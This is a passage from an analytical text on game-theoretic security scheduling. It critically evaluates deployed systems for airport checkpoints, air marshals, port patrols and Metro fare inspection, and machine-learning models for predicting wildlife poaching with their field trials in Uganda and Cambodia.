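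The 0.27 plan is the best one against a careless attacker, but it gains only 0.1 there over the 0.34 plan and loses 0.7 in every other case. The defender would have to be about 86 per cent sure that he is careless for it to be worth choosing. It also isn't safe if actual coverage could be off by 0.1, because he might then attack target 2 and leave her with −3.7.

In a larger game, the defender should start by checking for near-ties, which takes little work. She lists the targets that are nearly best for the attacker and compares her own payoffs at each. If her payoffs are similar, as in the larger network under the newer ratings, more elaborate models will gain her little. If they are far apart, then whatever else she does, she should move coverage until the attacker clearly prefers the target she would rather he attacked.

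She should then set aside errors that can't hurt her. In a zero-sum game, for example, the standard plan already protects her from the attacker's mistakes and misperceptions, though not from guards who fail to turn up. She should describe each remaining error with probabilities if she has records of it and with limits otherwise, then solve for all of them together. Quantal response is a reasonable way to include the attacker's mistakes, with λ converted to the game's payoff scale. She should score the resulting plan, a bolder plan and a more cautious one against each error alone and in pairs.

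A plan is probably too cautious if a bolder one does better against most of the attackers and only slightly worse against the rest, as the 0.34 plan does here. It may also be too cautious if it stops changing when she widens the ranges, because by then it has usually reached the maximin strategy. She should also check which errors combine to produce the worst case. If the guard must be missing, the attacker must misread both targets and his prize must be at the top of its range, all on the same day, she should estimate how likely that combination is and reconsider whether the plan is worthwhile.

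## Case studies: airports, ports and city trains

Before a defender can compute any of these plans, someone has to decide who might attack, what the attackers want, what they can see and how often guards will fail to turn up. Nobody can derive the answers from theory. Milind Tambe's research group at the University of Southern California had to find them for four agencies: the police at Los Angeles airport, the US air marshals, the US Coast Guard, and the Los Angeles Sheriff's Department, which patrols the city's Metro. The group also ran most of the evaluations of its own programs.

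### ARMOR: checkpoints and dog teams at Los Angeles airport

The airport police used ARMOR to choose which roads to put checkpoints on and which terminals to send dog teams to. They tried it for six months at the checkpoints on Century Boulevard, the airport's main access road, and put it into routine use in February 2008, according to the article *Police behaving predictably*.

The payoffs came from sessions with security experts. Pita, Jain and colleagues explain in *Deployed ARMOR Protection* that each payoff depended on the damage an attacker could do by using a particular road, the attacker's resources, and the chance that a checkpoint would catch him, which falls as traffic grows. The game was not zero-sum, because an attacker might gain publicity even from a failed attack. For the dog patrols, the police asked for four types of attacker, any of whom could also choose not to attack.

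Nobody could check these payoffs against real attacks, so the designers varied some of them to see whether the schedule changed. When they quadrupled the police's losses from a successful attack, the schedule stayed the same with one or three checkpoints and almost the same with two. This is limited reassurance, because the test left the attacker's payoffs unchanged. In the two-target game, quadrupling the defender's loss at target 2 also leaves the standard solution at an even split, whereas a 10 per cent error in one of the attacker's payoffs changes the defender's payoff from 4.9 to −4.9. Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010) concede in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* that arbitrary changes in the payoffs can change the schedule arbitrarily. However, the payoff from the dog patrols hardly changed when simulated attackers broke ties at random or against the police.

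ARMOR assumes that the attacker knows the exact probability of each checkpoint, but records of one shift over two weeks suggest that these probabilities would be hard to learn. Pita and colleagues give percentages for five locations that are consistent with 21 checkpoints a week. On that count, the police set up one checkpoint at location 2 and none at location 4 in the first week, then five at location 2 and three at location 4 in the second. An attacker who watched only the first week might have concluded that the road at location 4 never had a checkpoint.

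The designers first tested ARMOR in simulation, comparing its schedules with uniform ones, which gave every option the same probability. Three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule did better than six on the uniform schedule. On a Friday, for example, the police's payoff was 1.37 with three teams on ARMOR's schedule and −1.47 with six on the uniform one. But the simulated attackers had exactly the payoffs, knowledge and rationality that ARMOR assumed.

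According to Taylor and colleagues, the police used to keep a single checkpoint in place all day, and its location followed a fixed, repeating sequence. Anyone who noted the sequence could predict where the checkpoint would be, so almost any random schedule, including a uniform one, would have been harder to beat.

Arrest records are much weaker evidence. In January 2009, seven stops at the checkpoints turned up firearms and led to five arrests. By that month the police had inspected 285,589 vehicles, or roughly 16,000 a month, as Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010) report in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning*. A driver with a gun in the car need not be planning an attack, and nobody knows how many guns got through, so Taylor and colleagues go too far when they suggest that the checkpoints were catching potential attackers at a high rate.

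The police reported more arrests for drugs and concealed firearms after adopting ARMOR (Pita, Bellamane and colleagues, 2009). However, a larger budget had also let them run several checkpoints at once instead of one, which would have increased arrests under any schedule. Pita and colleagues warn that the arrest figures did not come from a controlled experiment.

The remaining evidence is the opinion of people who knew the airport. An assistant chief of the airport police told a Congressional hearing that the airport was safer than it had been eighteen months earlier, partly because of ARMOR. Israeli transport security experts who reviewed the airport called the program a key part of its defences. The police could override any schedule but chose not to, which the designers take as a sign of confidence. But the police had objected to one early version because it planned the dog patrols in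 too much detail.

### IRIS: too many flights to value one by one

At the airport, experts could enter the payoffs for each terminal by hand, but the air marshals had to consider tens of thousands of flights a day, each with four payoffs. *IRIS*, by Tsai, Rathi and colleagues, describes a program that calculates a flight's value from attributes such as the number of passengers, the cities at each end and the flight path.

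This saves a great deal of work, but an error in one weight affects every target with that attribute. If the experts give too little weight to flights over crowded cities, they will undervalue every such flight. Payoff intervals describe this mistake poorly because they let the error at each target vary independently. Varying the weight on each attribute would be a better test of the plan.

IRIS also assumes that attackers observe the schedule, which is less plausible for air marshals than for checkpoints because marshals travel undercover. The assumption matters more for marshals as well. There is a proof that a Stackelberg plan also works against an attacker who can't observe the schedule, but it doesn't cover guards who fly fixed tours.

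The best outside evidence for IRIS is that the Federal Air Marshal Service began using it in a pilot program for international flights after its own testing and review. This shows that the schedules were workable, but it is little evidence about whether they would stop a hijacker.

### PROTECT: why the Coast Guard gave up perfect rationality

In April 2011, the Coast Guard began using PROTECT to schedule boat patrols in Boston. It had considered every US port for the first test and chose Boston for its relatively simple geography and mix of targets, according to Defense Media Network.

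A contracted firm of risk analysts valued the targets by the deaths, injuries and economic damage an attack would cause. An, Shieh and colleagues (2012) explain in *PROTECT* that the designers then made the game zero-sum for simplicity. Giving the attacker separate payoffs would have required them to find out how his view of each outcome differed from the Coast Guard's. The designers planned to relax the zero-sum assumption later.

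The first version of the Coast Guard model planned routes from target to target. This would have required travel times for hundreds of pairs of targets, and the Coast Guard considered it micromanagement, so the designers grouped the targets into nine patrol areas. They also stopped treating each target as either covered or uncovered, because a boat that passes by is less likely to catch an attacker than one that stays to inspect. Instead, they gave each activity its own probability of success, based on how long it took.

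PROTECT was the first deployed system to use quantal response. The designers cite laboratory experiments in which it did better than its competitors. Shieh, An and colleagues (2012), in *PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond*, add that the change followed advice from Coast Guard headquarters and from a team of mock attackers. Because the game was zero-sum, the standard plan already guaranteed a minimum payoff against any attacker. Quantal response offers a higher payoff against attackers who make mistakes, but a weaker guarantee against those who don't.

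The designers had no attack data to fit, so they chose λ by judgement. For Boston, the model predicted that nearly all attacks would hit one target at λ = 4 and that they would be spread almost evenly at λ = 0.5. Coast Guard experts thought a broad range was plausible, so the designers treated every value from 0.5 to 4 as equally likely. They computed a plan for each of several values, tested each plan against attackers from the whole range, and kept the plan for λ = 1.5 because it had the highest average payoff.

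This value is close to what laboratory data would have suggested. The attacker's payoffs in Boston ran from −5 to 10, and on that scale the estimates from Guards and Treasures become 0.7 to 1.2, so PROTECT's attacker is slightly more rational than the volunteers. On the scale of the two-target game, the experts' range for λ of 0.5 to 4 becomes 3.75 to 30. The best coverage of target 1 then runs from 0.34 to 0.46, and the chosen value gives 0.42. Going from one end of the experts' range to the other would therefore change which target the guard protects on about one day in eight.

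In simulations of the port, the quantal plan beat the standard one against attackers across the whole range. When actual coverage could differ from the plan by up to 0.1 or 0.2, it did better at every λ tested, from 0 to 6. Shieh and colleagues attribute this to the standard plan leaving several targets equally bad for the defender, so that a missed patrol at any of them creates a new weak point. The quantal plan usually has a single worst target, so a missed patrol elsewhere does less harm. Because all the simulated attackers followed quantal response, these tests couldn't show whether it was the right model.

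### Before and after in Boston

The Coast Guard compared its patrols before and after it adopted PROTECT. Before, the crews made many visits on one day of the week and few on another, and on some days they visited less valuable areas more often than more valuable ones. Afterwards, no day had unusually few visits, and the more valuable areas got more visits throughout the week. The published charts omit the actual numbers for security reasons. They show that the crews carried out a less predictable schedule, but not how an attacker would respond to it.

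The mock attackers came closer to answering that question. The Coast Guard asked this team to judge the port as someone with ties to al-Qaeda would, given such a person's aims, skills and resources. The team concluded that the patrols deterred attacks better after the change. Neither paper on PROTECT gives a figure for the improvement or describes how the team measured it. The team had also advised on the design, so it was not independent.

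During the same period, the mock attackers also gave the boat crews better guidance on how to patrol, and the Coast Guard redrew the patrol areas. Crews had documented no illicit activity before PROTECT and reported some afterwards, with no increase in boats or staff. An and colleagues say this result justifies the model, but they also credit the better guidance, and the before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

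Coast Guard staff sometimes doubted that the schedules were random. In one 60-day test, no patrol started at 4 am or 4 pm, and staff asked whether the program was broken. The program was working correctly. If each of 60 patrols is equally likely to start at any of 24 hours, about two hours will go unused on average. The designers had to prepare a briefing on probability, because crews who distrust a schedule may not follow it.

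### TRUSTS: schedules that broke when officers did their job

Passengers on the Los Angeles Metro had to buy a ticket, but no gates stopped them from boarding without one. The system had about 300,000 riders a day, and a 2007 estimate put its losses from fare evasion at $5.6 million. TRUSTS treated riders as the attackers and scheduled the officers who checked tickets on trains and in stations.

Payoffs were much easier to set than at an airport. A ticket cost $1.50, and the designers set the fine at $100 in the model. Officers could fine evaders $200 but often only warned them. Yin explains that the model's riders are perfectly rational and indifferent to risk, so they buy a ticket only if the chance of an inspection is at least 1.5 per cent. The Sheriff's Department wants to maximise revenue from tickets and fines, which makes the game zero-sum. The designers kept the schedules simple so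 that officers would make fewer mistakes following them.

The schedules still failed when the Sheriff's Department tested them, and officers had to interrupt four of the five trials. An officer who stops to write a fare evader a citation misses the next train, which makes the rest of a schedule tied to the timetable useless. Officers often abandoned the schedule altogether.

The earlier methods for execution errors don't solve this problem. RECON, for example, chooses coverage that can withstand a few missed patrols, but it doesn't tell a delayed officer where to go next. Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues (2014), in *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty*, rebuilt the model as a Markov decision process, in which an officer's next place and time depend on the current ones, the action taken and chance. The solution gives the probability of each next move from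 every place and time an officer might reach, including after a delay. An officer who falls behind enters his location in a phone app and gets a new schedule from there.

The exact problem is hard to solve because a rider can pay only one fine per trip, however many officers check him. Delle Fave and colleagues dropped that limit, which gave them a linear program that slightly overstates revenue. In simulations, the resulting plan earned more than 99 per cent of the overstated figure, so the simplification lost little revenue.

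The researchers didn't know how likely delays were or how long they would last, so they built many versions of the model. Each version had five possible delays of up to 30 minutes, with its own probabilities for them. The researchers computed a plan for each version, tested it on all the others, and kept the plan whose worst result was best.

In simulations of the Red line without delays, 11 per cent of riders evaded the fare under the old schedules. With a 5 per cent chance of a delay at each step, evasion under those schedules rose to 74 per cent if delayed officers went back to base and to 44 per cent if they continued at random. Evasion barely rose under the new plan. Part of the jump under the old schedules occurs because the simulated riders are perfectly rational and all stop paying as soon as the expected fine falls below $1.50. Real riders would probably change their habits more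 gradually.

### The field trial

The Sheriff's Department tested the new schedules on the Blue line, which has 22 stations, over 21 weekdays in July and August 2013. Two officers patrolled for up to two hours each day. They followed a game-theoretic schedule on 11 days, for a total of 855 minutes, and a schedule that chose each move at random with equal odds on the other 10 days, for 765 minutes. Both kinds of schedule could be updated after a delay. The officers didn't know which kind they had, and they could move to a better place if they thought the schedule was wasting their time.

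| Average per 30 minutes | Game-theoretic schedule | Random schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers checked | 96.8 | 60.9 |
| Evaders caught | 15.5 | 9.6 |
| Warnings | 10.4 | 6.5 |
| Citations | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| Evaders caught per 100 passengers checked | 16.0 | 15.7 |

Officers caught 63 per cent more evaders on the game-theoretic schedule than on the random one, even though they chose to leave the random schedule on eight of its ten days and had their own judgement to help them. They never left the game-theoretic schedule.

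The gain came from checking more people, because the schedule used ridership data to send officers to busier trains and stations. As the last row of the table shows, the officers were no more likely to find an evader among the people they checked. Checking more people is a real benefit, but a fixed patrol of the busiest places might have done as well in so short a trial. Delle Fave and colleagues acknowledge that they had no time to test one, but say that a fixed patrol becomes predictable in the long term and that effective randomisation was one of the department's main reasons for taking part.

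They also accept that 21 days of short patrols gave riders too little time to learn the odds. The trial therefore tested the plan as a maximin strategy, but not the assumption that riders observe patrols and respond. The differences the trial found were statistically significant, but the tests treat each half-hour as independent. Half-hours on the same day shared the same officers, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

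The trial was more conclusive about interruptions. Officers asked for a new schedule because of delays 34 times, or about once every 48 minutes, and the app supplied one each time. The average delay was 12 minutes and the longest was 20, within the 30 minutes the model allowed. There is no direct comparison with the old fixed schedules because the department could not accept failures in the field and recommended against testing those schedules again.

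The results can also be used to check some of the model's inputs. The designers had assumed that a team checks three passengers a minute, and teams on the game-theoretic schedule checked 3.2. The designers had called 6 per cent a conservative estimate of the share of potential evaders, but 16 per cent of the passengers checked had no valid ticket. Two-thirds of those caught got only a warning. If a warning costs nothing and every citation costs $200, the average penalty was about $65, not the $100 assumed in the model. A rational rider would then buy a ticket only if the chance of an inspection were at least 2.3 per cent, about 1.5 times the model's threshold.

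### Judging a defence against attacks that rarely come

A trial like this is impossible for terrorism because attacks are too rare. Suppose that without a new patrol schedule, an airport would suffer an average of one attack every 20 years, at random times. With the schedule, it would have to go about 60 years without an attack before luck became an implausible explanation. Estimating λ would take even longer, since 100 attacks in the earlier example only narrowed it to between 1 and 3.2.

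Taylor and colleagues describe the other obstacles. The main benefit may be deterrence, and nobody can count the attacks that people decided against. An agency could switch the system off on some days and compare results, but that would be impractical and perhaps unethical. A mock attack on live defences is dangerous unless some guards know about it, and telling them makes the test less realistic. An attacker may also choose another target instead, which would count as a success for the airport but a failure for that target.

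One suggested way to evaluate ARMOR is to compare arrests at checkpoints with arrests by other means before and after its introduction, but the police treat those figures as sensitive. The comparison would also have been hard to interpret because the number of checkpoints increased too.

Fare evasion provides data that terrorism doesn't, but about a different kind of attacker. A rider who risks a fine to save $1.50 makes the choice every day and loses little from a mistake, unlike a group planning one large attack. The Metro trial's finding that officers can follow a randomised schedule and recover from delays should apply to other agencies, though its evidence about who evades fares and how often probably won't.

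The evaluators were seldom independent. The designers ran the simulations and analysed the Metro trial, Coast Guard staff co-wrote both papers on PROTECT, and a member of the Sheriff's Department co-wrote the paper on the Metro trial. This is hard to avoid when only the agency has the data. Taylor and colleagues, themselves designers, respond that no single test is conclusive and that an agency should combine several weak ones. They find strong evidence in the tests available to them that ARMOR's schedules are better than handmade or uniform ones.

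That conclusion seems right for the handmade schedules, since a repeating sequence is a poor defence against anyone who watches. But they admit that a comparison with more sophisticated methods may need further evidence. The choice between quantal response and perfect rationality is such a comparison, and none of the field data is relevant to it.

### Spread and continued use

PROTECT reached New York in early 2012 and then Los Angeles and Long Beach, according to The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles*. An undated project page, CREATE's *Developing the Science and Applications of Security Games*, also lists Houston. It is unclear from these accounts whether any agency was still using ARMOR, IRIS, PROTECT or TRUSTS in 2025 or 2026. If an agency kept paying for a program after its designers had left, that would be useful evidence that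 staff valued the schedules, but it wouldn't show that the schedules deterred attackers.

CREATE also explains why the designers moved on to illegal fishing, urban crime and poaching. The original model assumes a single attack by a highly strategic opponent about whom the defender has little or no data. The newer problems involve many different offenders who act repeatedly and often on impulse, and the crimes leave enough records for a defender to learn from.

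## Case study: poaching patrols

Wildlife parks became the main testing ground for attacker models because poachers attack often and leave traces that rangers can record. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (De Nittis and Trovò, 2018) notes that poachers also put little time or surveillance into each attack, so their mistakes matter more than a terrorist group's. Many set wire snares, which cost between 50 cents and two dollars each, according to *Exploiting Data and Human Knowledge for Predicting Wildlife Poaching* (2018). Rangers remove the snares they find and record their locations. Records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda go back to 2003. Researchers divide the park into 2,522 one-square-kilometre cells and treat each as a target.

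### What rangers miss

The records include only the poaching that rangers found. An empty entry may mean that there was no snare or that rangers missed it, and a cell that nobody patrolled has no entry at all. Airport security differs because people learn of a bombing whether or not a guard was there.

O'Kelly, Rowcliffe and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental estimation of snare detectability for robust threat monitoring*, measured how often searchers miss snares. In a Cambodian reserve, seven teams set 115 harmless replicas of snares and snare lines in 22 plots of one square kilometre. Two other teams then searched each plot, each walking about two kilometres. A single search found about 20 per cent of the replicas, and the two searches together found 30 per cent. An ordinary patrol probably misses more, because these searchers knew there was something to find and team leaders had tried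 to recruit local people with experience of snaring.

Some replicas were also much easier to find than others. Both teams found 11 of the same replicas, compared with about 5 expected if all had been equally hard to find. A textbook method for estimating a hidden total multiplies the number of replicas each team found and divides by the overlap. Here it gives 21 × 25 / 11, or about 48 replicas, less than half the true number.

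Missed attacks also distort a fitted attacker model. In the earlier two-target example, the defender covered target 1 with probability 0.4, recorded 70 attacks there and 30 on target 2, and estimated λ at 2.1. Suppose she now learns of an attack only if the guard is present. She records 28 attacks on target 1 and 18 on target 2, and her estimate of λ falls to 1.1. The attackers look more careless than they are because she sees a larger share of the attacks at the target she guards more. In this game the mistake lowers her payoff only from 2.06 to 2.02, and she can correct it by dividing each count by that target's coverage. Rangers can't do this so easily, because their chance of finding a snare also depends on the vegetation, the slope and how far they walk.

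### From PAWS to CAPTURE

PAWS, the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security, began in 2014 as a patrol planner based on SUQR. It derived payoffs from features of each cell, such as animal density.

Estimates of animal density are rough, so the defender may not know what each cell is worth to a poacher. *Making the most of our regrets* (Nguyen, Delle Fave and colleagues, 2015) presents ARROW, a method that looks for the patrol plan with the smallest maximum regret over the possible payoffs. ARROW can assume that poachers follow a behavioural model or, where there is too little data to fit one, that they are perfectly rational. The paper also proposes ways to choose where drones should collect better data, though better payoff estimates don't help with snares that rangers missed.

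Nguyen, Sinha and colleagues (2016), in *CAPTURE*, list three unrealistic assumptions in the SUQR version of PAWS: rangers find every sign of poaching, poachers' past activity doesn't affect their next choice, and the number of poachers is known. Their own model, CAPTURE, has one formula for attacks and another for finds:

$$\Pr(\text{attack}) = \ell(b_0 + b_1 c + b_2 a + \mathbf{b}\cdot\mathbf{x}), \qquad \Pr(\text{find} \mid \text{attack}) = c\,\ell(w_0 + \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}).$$

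Here $\ell(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, $c$ is the patrol coverage of the cell, and $a$ is 1 if poachers attacked the cell in the previous period and 0 otherwise. The list $\mathbf{x}$ holds seven features, including animal density, slope, habitat and distance to roads. Because rangers don't observe every attack, the program alternates between estimating where the unobserved attacks were, given the current weights, and refitting the weights to those estimates.

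Nguyen and colleagues trained CAPTURE on four years of records from Queen Elizabeth National Park and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for eight test years. They scored each model by the chance that it ranks a random cell with a find above a random cell without one, so guessing scores 0.5. CAPTURE averaged about 0.74. SUQR, which had outperformed rival models in experiments with paid volunteers, averaged about 0.57, little better than guessing.

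CAPTURE's weight on patrol coverage is harder to believe. For one type of poaching in one season, it went from −10.69 in 2009 to −0.7 in 2011 and −17.39 in 2014. Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as a change in how strongly patrols influenced poachers. It seems more likely that the estimate is unstable, because coverage appears in both formulas. More patrolling deters poachers but also reveals more of their snares, and the two effects are hard to separate using only records of finds.

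### Decision trees beat the behavioural model

Kar, Ford and colleagues (2017), in *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching*, found that CAPTURE was poor at predicting the attacks themselves, sometimes giving 80 per cent of the park's cells an attack probability of almost 1. They suggest that this happens because the fitting procedure rewards correct predictions of what patrols find, so a good detection formula can make up for a bad attack formula. They tried simplifying the detection formula, using the previous period's patrols instead of the current ones, and penalising inaccessible cells, but none solved the problem.

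Their replacement, INTERCEPT, uses decision trees instead of modelling how a poacher chooses. A decision tree sorts cells by a series of yes-or-no questions about their features. INTERCEPT combines the votes of five trees to predict whether poachers are liable to attack each cell, and two of the trees also use information about whether neighbouring cells look vulnerable.

| | CAPTURE, 2014 | INTERCEPT, 2014 | CAPTURE, 2015 | INTERCEPT, 2015 |
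|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of flagged cells with a recorded attack | 25% | 37% | 13% | 63% |
| Share of attacked cells that the model flagged | 39% | 45% | 63% | 41% |

The design of the comparison somewhat favours INTERCEPT. CAPTURE produces probabilities, and Kar and colleagues flagged every cell with at least the average probability, which can be many cells. They also compared voting rules on the test years themselves. But INTERCEPT was still clearly better at predicting finds on a measure that needs no cutoff, scoring 0.49 to CAPTURE's 0.29 in 2015. It was also more practical, because CAPTURE took about six hours to run, and a conservation expert could read the rules in INTERCEPT's trees and check whether they made sense.

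This result shows that a simple forecast can beat an elaborate behavioural model when the data are few and noisy, but it is weaker evidence against modelling the attacker's reasoning. CAPTURE adds up weighted features, while trees can represent thresholds and combinations of features. Logistic regression also adds up weighted features but does not account for hidden attacks or past ones, and it did even worse than CAPTURE, predicting no attacks. The weighted sum, rather than the idea that poachers weigh risk against reward, may therefore have been part of the problem. INTERCEPT also has an easier task, because it predicts where poachers will go if patrols stay much as they were, whereas a planner needs to know where they will go if patrols change.

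### Field tests in Uganda and Cambodia

Kar and colleagues sent rangers to two areas of nine square kilometres each that INTERCEPT had flagged and rangers had seldom patrolled. In a month they made 25 finds, including a poached elephant, a roll of elephant snares and a cache of ten antelope snares, compared with a historical average of 2.3 a month. However, 19 of the 25 were signs of trespassing, such as litter and ashes. Excluding these, they made 6 finds, compared with an average of 2.1. The historical average was probably low because rangers had seldom looked there. The test also had no comparison area.

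In *Taking It for a Test Drive*, Gholami, Ford and colleagues (2017) tested a newer model in the same park. Over five months, rangers patrolled 27 areas without knowing which the model rated as high-risk. They made 15 snare observations in the 5 high-risk areas and 4 in the 22 low-risk ones. Per kilometre, they made more than ten times as many observations in the high-risk areas.

But rangers found snares in only two of the high-risk areas and three of the low-risk ones. If those five areas had been distributed at random, at least two would have fallen in the high-risk group about 22 per cent of the time. The large difference in total finds came from many finds in one or two areas.

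*Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) reports larger tests in Murchison Falls, another Ugandan park, and in Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. By then PAWS used a set of predictors. Each ignored records of finding no poaching in cells where rangers had patrolled less than a certain distance. That distance differed between predictors, so the least reliable of these records counted least.

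In both parks the researchers chose places that rangers had seldom patrolled, so that the model couldn't succeed just by repeating old patterns. In Srepok, they chose five 9 km² blocks from each of the top, middle and bottom fifths of predicted risk, following the park manager's criteria, such as road access. Rangers in both parks didn't know the risk ratings of the places they patrolled. The table shows in how many of the patrolled cells they found signs of poaching.

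| Trial | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Nov–Dec 2017 | 6 of 18 | 5 of 21 | 2 of 10 |
| Murchison Falls, Jan–Mar 2018 | 17 of 36 | 7 of 34 | 1 of 13 |
| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | 14 of 42 | 5 of 40 | 0 of 36 |
| Srepok, Feb–Mar 2019 | 7 of 22 | 2 of 25 | none |

The Srepok results are the most convincing, because rangers put similar effort into the low-risk blocks and found nothing there. The differences were statistically significant in both parks, but the tests treated neighbouring cells as independent. With only 15 blocks in Srepok, the true uncertainty is larger than the tests indicate.

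The results of the first Murchison Falls trial are much less clear. Rangers covered about 4 kilometres in each high-risk cell and 1.3 in each low-risk one, and they find more snares when they search more. Per 100 kilometres patrolled, they found signs of poaching in 8 high-risk cells and 16 low-risk ones. This measure is biased against heavily patrolled cells because it counts each cell only once, however many snares it contains, but the trial still gives little support to the risk ratings. In the second trial, the high-risk group scored higher than the low-risk group on both measures.

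The rangers at Murchison Falls spent more effort in high-risk areas without being told the ratings, which suggests that they already had a good idea of where to look. None of these tests compared the model's choice of areas with the rangers' own, so they show that the predictions contain useful information but not how much that information adds to what rangers already know.

In the first month at Srepok, rangers removed more than 1,000 snares, compared with 200 or 300 in a normal month. This is a before-and-after comparison, and the number of rangers had more than doubled since 2016. Rangers found poaching in 32 cells that month, but in only 19 cells within the test blocks over two months, so some of the snares probably came from elsewhere in the park.

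### Do poachers move when patrols do?

A forecast is enough to plan patrols only if poachers don't react to the patrols. Suppose the defender in the two-target game has long used the nudged plan against perfectly rational attackers. Every recorded attack was on target 1, so a forecast based on the records would predict the next attack there, and it would be right as long as she kept the plan. But if she responds to the forecast by keeping the guard at target 1, the attackers move to target 2 and her payoff falls from 4.9 to −10.

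In *Game Theory on the Ground*, Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2020) looked for poachers' reactions to patrols in Ugandan patrol records from 2010 to 2016. Their model gives each cell its own fixed attractiveness and adjusts for current patrol effort, which affects how many snares rangers find. In Queen Elizabeth, an extra standard deviation of patrolling in one month cut the odds of a find in the next month by about 15 per cent. An extra standard deviation over a year cut the odds in the following year by about 26 per cent. The yearly coefficient for Murchison Falls is the same to three decimal places (−0.306). Its three-month coefficient is about twice Queen Elizabeth's (−0.162 against −0.077), but almost equal to Queen Elizabeth's one-month coefficient (−0.165). These close matches are odd because rangers find poaching three times as often in Murchison Falls, so it is hard to know how much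 independent support that park adds.

Poachers in these parks seldom see a patrol. Of 2,063 observations of poaching in Queen Elizabeth, only 111 were sightings of poachers, and 54 of those led to an arrest or a fine. Xu and colleagues therefore expected the removal of snares, which poachers notice, to deter them more than patrolling alone. The yearly estimates are consistent with this (−0.52 for past finds, −0.31 for past effort), but the monthly ones aren't (−0.14 and −0.17). Either way, a model in which poachers have limited observation describes them better than one in which they know the exact coverage.

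Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security*, added patrols in neighbouring cells to the model. Cells tended to have more poaching after periods of heavier patrolling in neighbouring cells, which they interpret as displacement. But the coefficient was 0.70 for the neighbours' patrols and only −0.10 for the cell's own. If these effects were causal, increasing patrols everywhere would increase poaching. A more likely explanation is that rangers concentrate on a district when they expect poaching there, and that the poaching lasts for several months and covers several cells. Poachers may well move in response to patrols, but these estimates are a poor guide to how many do.

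Many parks use a simpler test for deterrence, dividing finds by patrol effort and checking whether the ratio falls as effort rises. Dobson, Milner-Gulland and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting deterrence from patrol data*, tried this on simulated poaching and found that it could miss deterrence or indicate it where there was none. The ratio also changes if animals migrate or demand for meat falls. Comparing changes in the ratio with changes in effort worked much better, provided the analyst knew roughly how long poachers take to react. The simulation treated the park as a single area, so it could not include displacement.

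Control areas are rare in this research because patrols are usually the only source of information about poaching. *The effect of warning signs on the presence of snare traps* reports a study in a Ugandan rainforest that did have one. In the part of the forest with signs, patrols found snares on a smaller share of days in the second year than in the first, while the part without signs showed no clear change. The study had only one area of each kind, so some other local change could explain the difference.

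### Newer models and current use

The 2021 study also introduced MIRROR, a planner that accounts for both deterrence and displacement. It plans patrols over several months because this month's patrols affect next month's poaching. Since the attractiveness of each cell is uncertain, it minimises maximum regret. Like the earlier regret method for payoff intervals, it builds a list of difficult cases, but it uses learning programs to search for both the cases and the patrol plans. The poachers in the model follow a formula based on the Ugandan estimates, including the doubtful one for displacement.

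Since 2025, researchers have also tried generative models, which can represent more complicated patterns than a weighted sum. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) uses a diffusion model, the type behind many image generators, to predict poaching inside a robust patrol planner. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Against Poaching*, note that this approach doesn't account for missed snares. Their model, WildFlow, models attacks and their detection separately, as CAPTURE did. A linear model makes a first prediction for each cell, and the generative model learns to correct it using information from neighbouring cells. Another component estimates the chance that a given visit would find a snare.

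Kong and colleagues scored the models by precision averaged over all possible cutoffs, where higher is better. WildFlow averaged 0.411 in Murchison Falls, compared with 0.384 for the best alternative and 0.367 for logistic regression. In Queen Elizabeth it averaged 0.205, and logistic regression came second with 0.186. WildFlow was best in five of the eight test years. Logistic regression had failed completely in the INTERCEPT tests, but here it had a detection model and beat most of the more complex alternatives. The two studies used different data and scoring, but the result weakens the case against weighted sums. Kong and colleagues report no field test of WildFlow and describe field pilots as a next step.

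PAWS has reached parks through SMART, the software that rangers in more than 800 protected areas were already using to record patrols in 2019. It is unclear in how many of these areas managers follow PAWS's predictions when planning patrols in 2026.

### Finds per patrol and animals saved

The field tests measured how often rangers found signs of poaching. Xu and colleagues (2019) used a calculation, not patrols, to support their claim that PAWS can increase snare detection by 30 per cent when its plans allow for uncertain predictions. Their planner gives each cell a score equal to its predicted finds minus a penalty for uncertainty. They used the same score to compare the plan with one that ignored uncertainty, so the plan designed to maximise the score was bound to do at least as well. The penalty can also send rangers away from cells with little data, so those cells continue to have few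 records.

Nobody has measured how many animals the patrols saved. Xu and colleagues count each snare removed as potentially one animal's life, but a snare might never have caught anything, and a poacher can replace it for two dollars or less. They also cite an estimate that rangers remove only about 10 per cent of snares. If better predictions increased finds by half, 85 per cent of the snares would still be in place. The case for patrols therefore depends mainly on deterrence. An agency that judges patrols by how many snares they find may mistake successful deterrence for failure, because deterred poachers set fewer snares.

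People who work in conservation often believe that patrols help. In *Evaluating synthetic substitutes to reduce illegal harvesting and support species recovery*, 16 of 22 interviewees called patrols a key reason for the recovery of a leopard population. The interviewees were informed but may not have been impartial, since at least 12 of them worked for the wildlife department or conservation organisations.

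To measure how much patrols reduce poaching, researchers would have to increase patrols in randomly chosen areas and then search those areas, their neighbours and some distant areas equally hard. They could plant replica snares to measure how many the searchers miss. They would also need to count animals over several years, because fewer snares in the searched areas could mean that poachers had moved elsewhere or switched to guns.
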